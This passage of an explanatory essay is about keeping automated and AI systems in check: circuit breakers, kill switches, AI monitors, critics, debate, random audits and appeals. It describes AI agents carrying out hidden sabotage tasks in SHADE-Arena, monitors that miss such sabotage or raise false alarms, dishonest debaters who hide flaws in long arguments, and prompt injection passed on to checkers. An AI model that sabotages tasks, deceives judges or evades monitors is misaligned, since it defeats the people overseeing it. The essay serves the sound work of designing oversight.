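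Its report also shows that the halt was partly manual. Futures staff at CME learned of each halt on a conference call and manually halted trading about a minute later, after some 4,400 more contracts had traded.

Other studies of the same four days report different immediate effects. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, from the exchanges' trade body, found that selling pressure eased and trading became cheaper after the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatility and wider gaps between buying and selling prices just after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most. Both findings can be true if the studies measured different lengths of time.

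### Selling before the limit

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell while they still can, and so cause it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Hui Chen of MIT, who modelled it with colleagues, told MIT Sloan that the fear of a halt makes the market more volatile. The researchers looked for the effect in E-mini trading between 2013 and 2020 by measuring how trading changed as prices approached a threshold. The trade body's study found the opposite in March 2020, when traders tended to hold back just before a halt. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought that prices had fallen faster as they neared the threshold.

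March 2020 is a poor test of whether traders sell in fear of a halt. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them just a second after it, so traders had almost no time to react that way on those days.

China's experience is more troubling. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. Prices reached both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended the system. Similarly, in New York on 27 October 1997, trading halted after a 4.5% fall, and prices then dropped quickly to the next threshold, at about 7%. In both cases the second limit was close to the first, so traders returning from the pause could anticipate another halt. The present American thresholds are six and seven percentage points apart. That spacing may explain why the first halt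 did not lead to a second in March 2020, although four cases are too few to be sure.

### Breeden's case for market-wide guardrails

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in June 2026 that financial regulation will have to rely more on safeguards of this kind. She said that having a human in the loop for every action of an AI agent is "unlikely to be realistic" because the technology is changing so quickly. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, noted that the length of software tasks AI could complete had been doubling every seven months in 2019 and every four months by 2024. An agent that does longer tasks takes more steps between human decisions, so a rule that a person must approve each step soon becomes impossible to follow or a formality.

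The Bank had said for years that its existing rules were enough, and Seers (2026) reported Breeden's speech as a possible change of approach. She said regulators may need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability, and asked whether firms can observe and contain what their agents do. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the Bank and its partners are also considering guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

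She did not set out how such a switch would work, and designing one is hard. A switch that stops all trading would be a circuit breaker, which exchanges already have. To stop only AI agents, somebody would have to identify their orders within seconds. Firms must already know which algorithm sent each order, so they could label the agents' orders. But if agents came to supply much of the market's liquidity, switching them off during a panic would remove buyers as well as sellers. Human traders would have to replace them, perhaps after years without practice.

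Payments may be easier to control. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests using financial infrastructure to monitor agents and restrict them in ways that can be undone. For example, a bank could give a shopping agent an account with a £200 daily limit and delay any payment to a new recipient by an hour. These controls would work without anyone knowing why the agent made a payment, but they would not prevent harm that involves no payment, such as disclosing the customer's address.

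### Letting machines check machines

A limit on size cannot separate a bad loan refusal from a good one of the same size. Where the content of a decision matters, organisations increasingly use a second AI system to check the first one's work. The strongest result so far for this approach comes from Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, in which the classifier far outperformed the human testers, but Anthropic had built both the agent and the classifier.

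Jonathan Kutasov and colleagues tested models from several companies as monitors in *SHADE-Arena* (2025). AI agents carried out an ordinary task, and in some runs a harmful secret task as well, while a monitor looked for signs of sabotage. The best monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one harmful run and one harmless run, it would rate the harmful one as more suspicious 87% of the time. Newer models have since replaced it, and the models they would have to monitor have also improved.

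A monitor with that score can still raise many false alarms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 89% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's classifier did, but also flags 1% of harmless ones. For every 10,000 actions, it will raise about 101 alarms, of which at most one is real. A person who has to decide on every alarm will soon be in the same position as the testers who approved prompts without reading them.

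An AI critic shows the reviewer where to look but leaves the decision to them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its comments to those of paid human experts 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, and caught about as many real bugs. A critic is most useful when its comments are easy to verify, for example when it names the faulty line and an input that makes it fail.

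In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Supporters of this method hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) by asking judges questions about stories they could not read. The debaters could read and quote the stories, and software checked that the quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

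A second system could similarly help the detective with 300 pages of witness statements by finding the statement that the first left out and showing it to her. Debate may help less when no quotation can settle the matter. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used weaker AI models as judges and found a clear benefit when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but mixed results on other kinds of question. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano (2020) described how a dishonest debater can build an argument so long that its opponent knows it contains a flaw but cannot find it. The judge then cannot tell the argument from a sound one.

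### Shared blind spots

A second checker helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 errors in 100. If their misses are independent, about one error gets past both. But if neither can recognise five of the errors, about five get past both, even though each checker still catches 90%.

AI models seem to share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying the checker from another supplier is sensible, but it may add less independence than it seems to.

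Programs written by people also tend to share failures. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program and ran each version a million times. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, probably because some cases are hard for everyone. A check that works differently from the model, such as a hard limit or a call to the applicant, is more likely to catch errors that a similar model misses.

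Somebody still has to approve the checker, and she may understand it no better than the system it checks. But her task is easier than the credit officer's, because she can give the checker 1,000 cases whose right answers she knows, plant errors in half of them, and count its misses and false alarms. The result covers only the kinds of error she planted and the version she tested. She should also include inputs written to deceive the checker, since an agent that reads a malicious web page may pass the page's instructions on to it. She should not work for the team that wants to launch the product.

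### Using human attention where it counts

Organisations can also ask people to check fewer things. Claude Code's users, for example, seem to think harder about a plan than about a single permission prompt. But the agent may depart from an approved plan. Software can reduce this risk by turning the plan into limits. If a user approves changes to three files, the system can block the agent from changing a fourth without asking again.

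In random deep checks, a reviewer examines a few files thoroughly instead of reviewing them all. Suppose the bank randomly picks two of the credit officer's 240 files each day, and a colleague spends half a day on each, tracing every debt. Any single wrong refusal has less than a 1% chance of being picked, so the checks hardly protect individual applicants. But they cover 500 files a year. If 1% of refusals are wrong, the colleague will find about five and has a 99% chance of finding at least one. The choice has to be random because a reviewer who picks files that look odd will miss errors in files that look ordinary.

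Officials in some American states check election results by comparing a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count. They examine more ballots when the result is close, so nobody has to trust the counting software. Colorado ran the first statewide audit of this kind in 2017.

Checks can also change how people behave. Benjamin Olken (2007) studied more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages, where the government normally audited about 4% of them. When officials told some villages that an audit was certain, the share of spending that went missing there fell by eight percentage points. The prospect of an audit might also lead managers to test an algorithm more carefully.

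Planted errors measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport X-ray machines add images of weapons to pictures of real bags, then display a message that it was a test. Suppose the bank mixes 20 false refusals into the officer's files over a month, and she catches eight of them, along with 12 real errors. A catch rate of 40% implies about 30 real errors, of which she missed 18. With only 20 tests, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%, so there could be between 19 and 63 real errors. The estimate also assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. The bank would have to withdraw the planted files before they had any effect, and tell staff that it runs such tests.

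The frequency of the planted errors matters too. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. A bank that tested its officers in a special session full of errors would therefore overestimate how many they catch in everyday work. Planting more errors in everyday work might keep reviewers alert, but it would also take more of their time.

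Appeals rely on the person affected by a decision to check it. That person has the best evidence and the strongest reason to look, but must know about the decision, understand it and have the energy to object. In Medicare Advantage, the American scheme in which private insurers cover older people, insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and insurers reversed nearly 82% of those, at least in part. The figures do not separate decisions made by software from those made by people. Nobody looked again at the other 88% of refusals, which were probably wrong less often because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

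Finally, an organisation can reduce the harm from mistakes by making actions reversible. The FCA's *Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* requires trading venues to be able to cancel trades when their own systems malfunction. But cancelling a trade can hurt someone who relied on it. If a trader bought shares at $10 in a crash and resold them at $30, cancelling only the first trade leaves her owing shares she no longer has. Organisations also need to test the undo function, because Knight spread the fault when it restored its old code.

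### A trade, a benefit refusal and a software change

Trades happen too fast for a person to approve each one, but the harm is easy to measure in money. The firm can therefore rely mainly on hard blocks, a running total for each original order, a throttle and a kill switch. People should approve the limits, review how often the controls are triggered, and have permission to stop trading before they know the cause. These measures don't protect against the danger from other firms with the same positions, which only exchanges and regulators can monitor.

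A benefit refusal is different because no limit on size can identify a wrong one, and the person refused may have no savings. An agency could still use the throttle. If its system normally refuses 5% of claims and one morning refuses 12%, it could hold the letters until somebody finds out why. Each letter should state the facts behind the decision, so that the claimant can spot a debt or an income that is not hers. Many people never appeal, so the agency also needs staff who can obtain the original records to check random cases in depth. Delaying the effect of a decision also helps. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must get a hearing before the state stops their payments. That protects people who already receive a benefit, but a new applicant has no payments to continue, so she needs a quick appeal or a provisional payment.

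Software changes are the easiest of the three to test, release in stages and undo, as long as the developer takes all of these steps. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers around the world and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Its automatic checker passed the file because of a bug, and the company released the update to everyone at once. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. If the company had first sent the update to one computer in a thousand, it would have crashed about 8,500.
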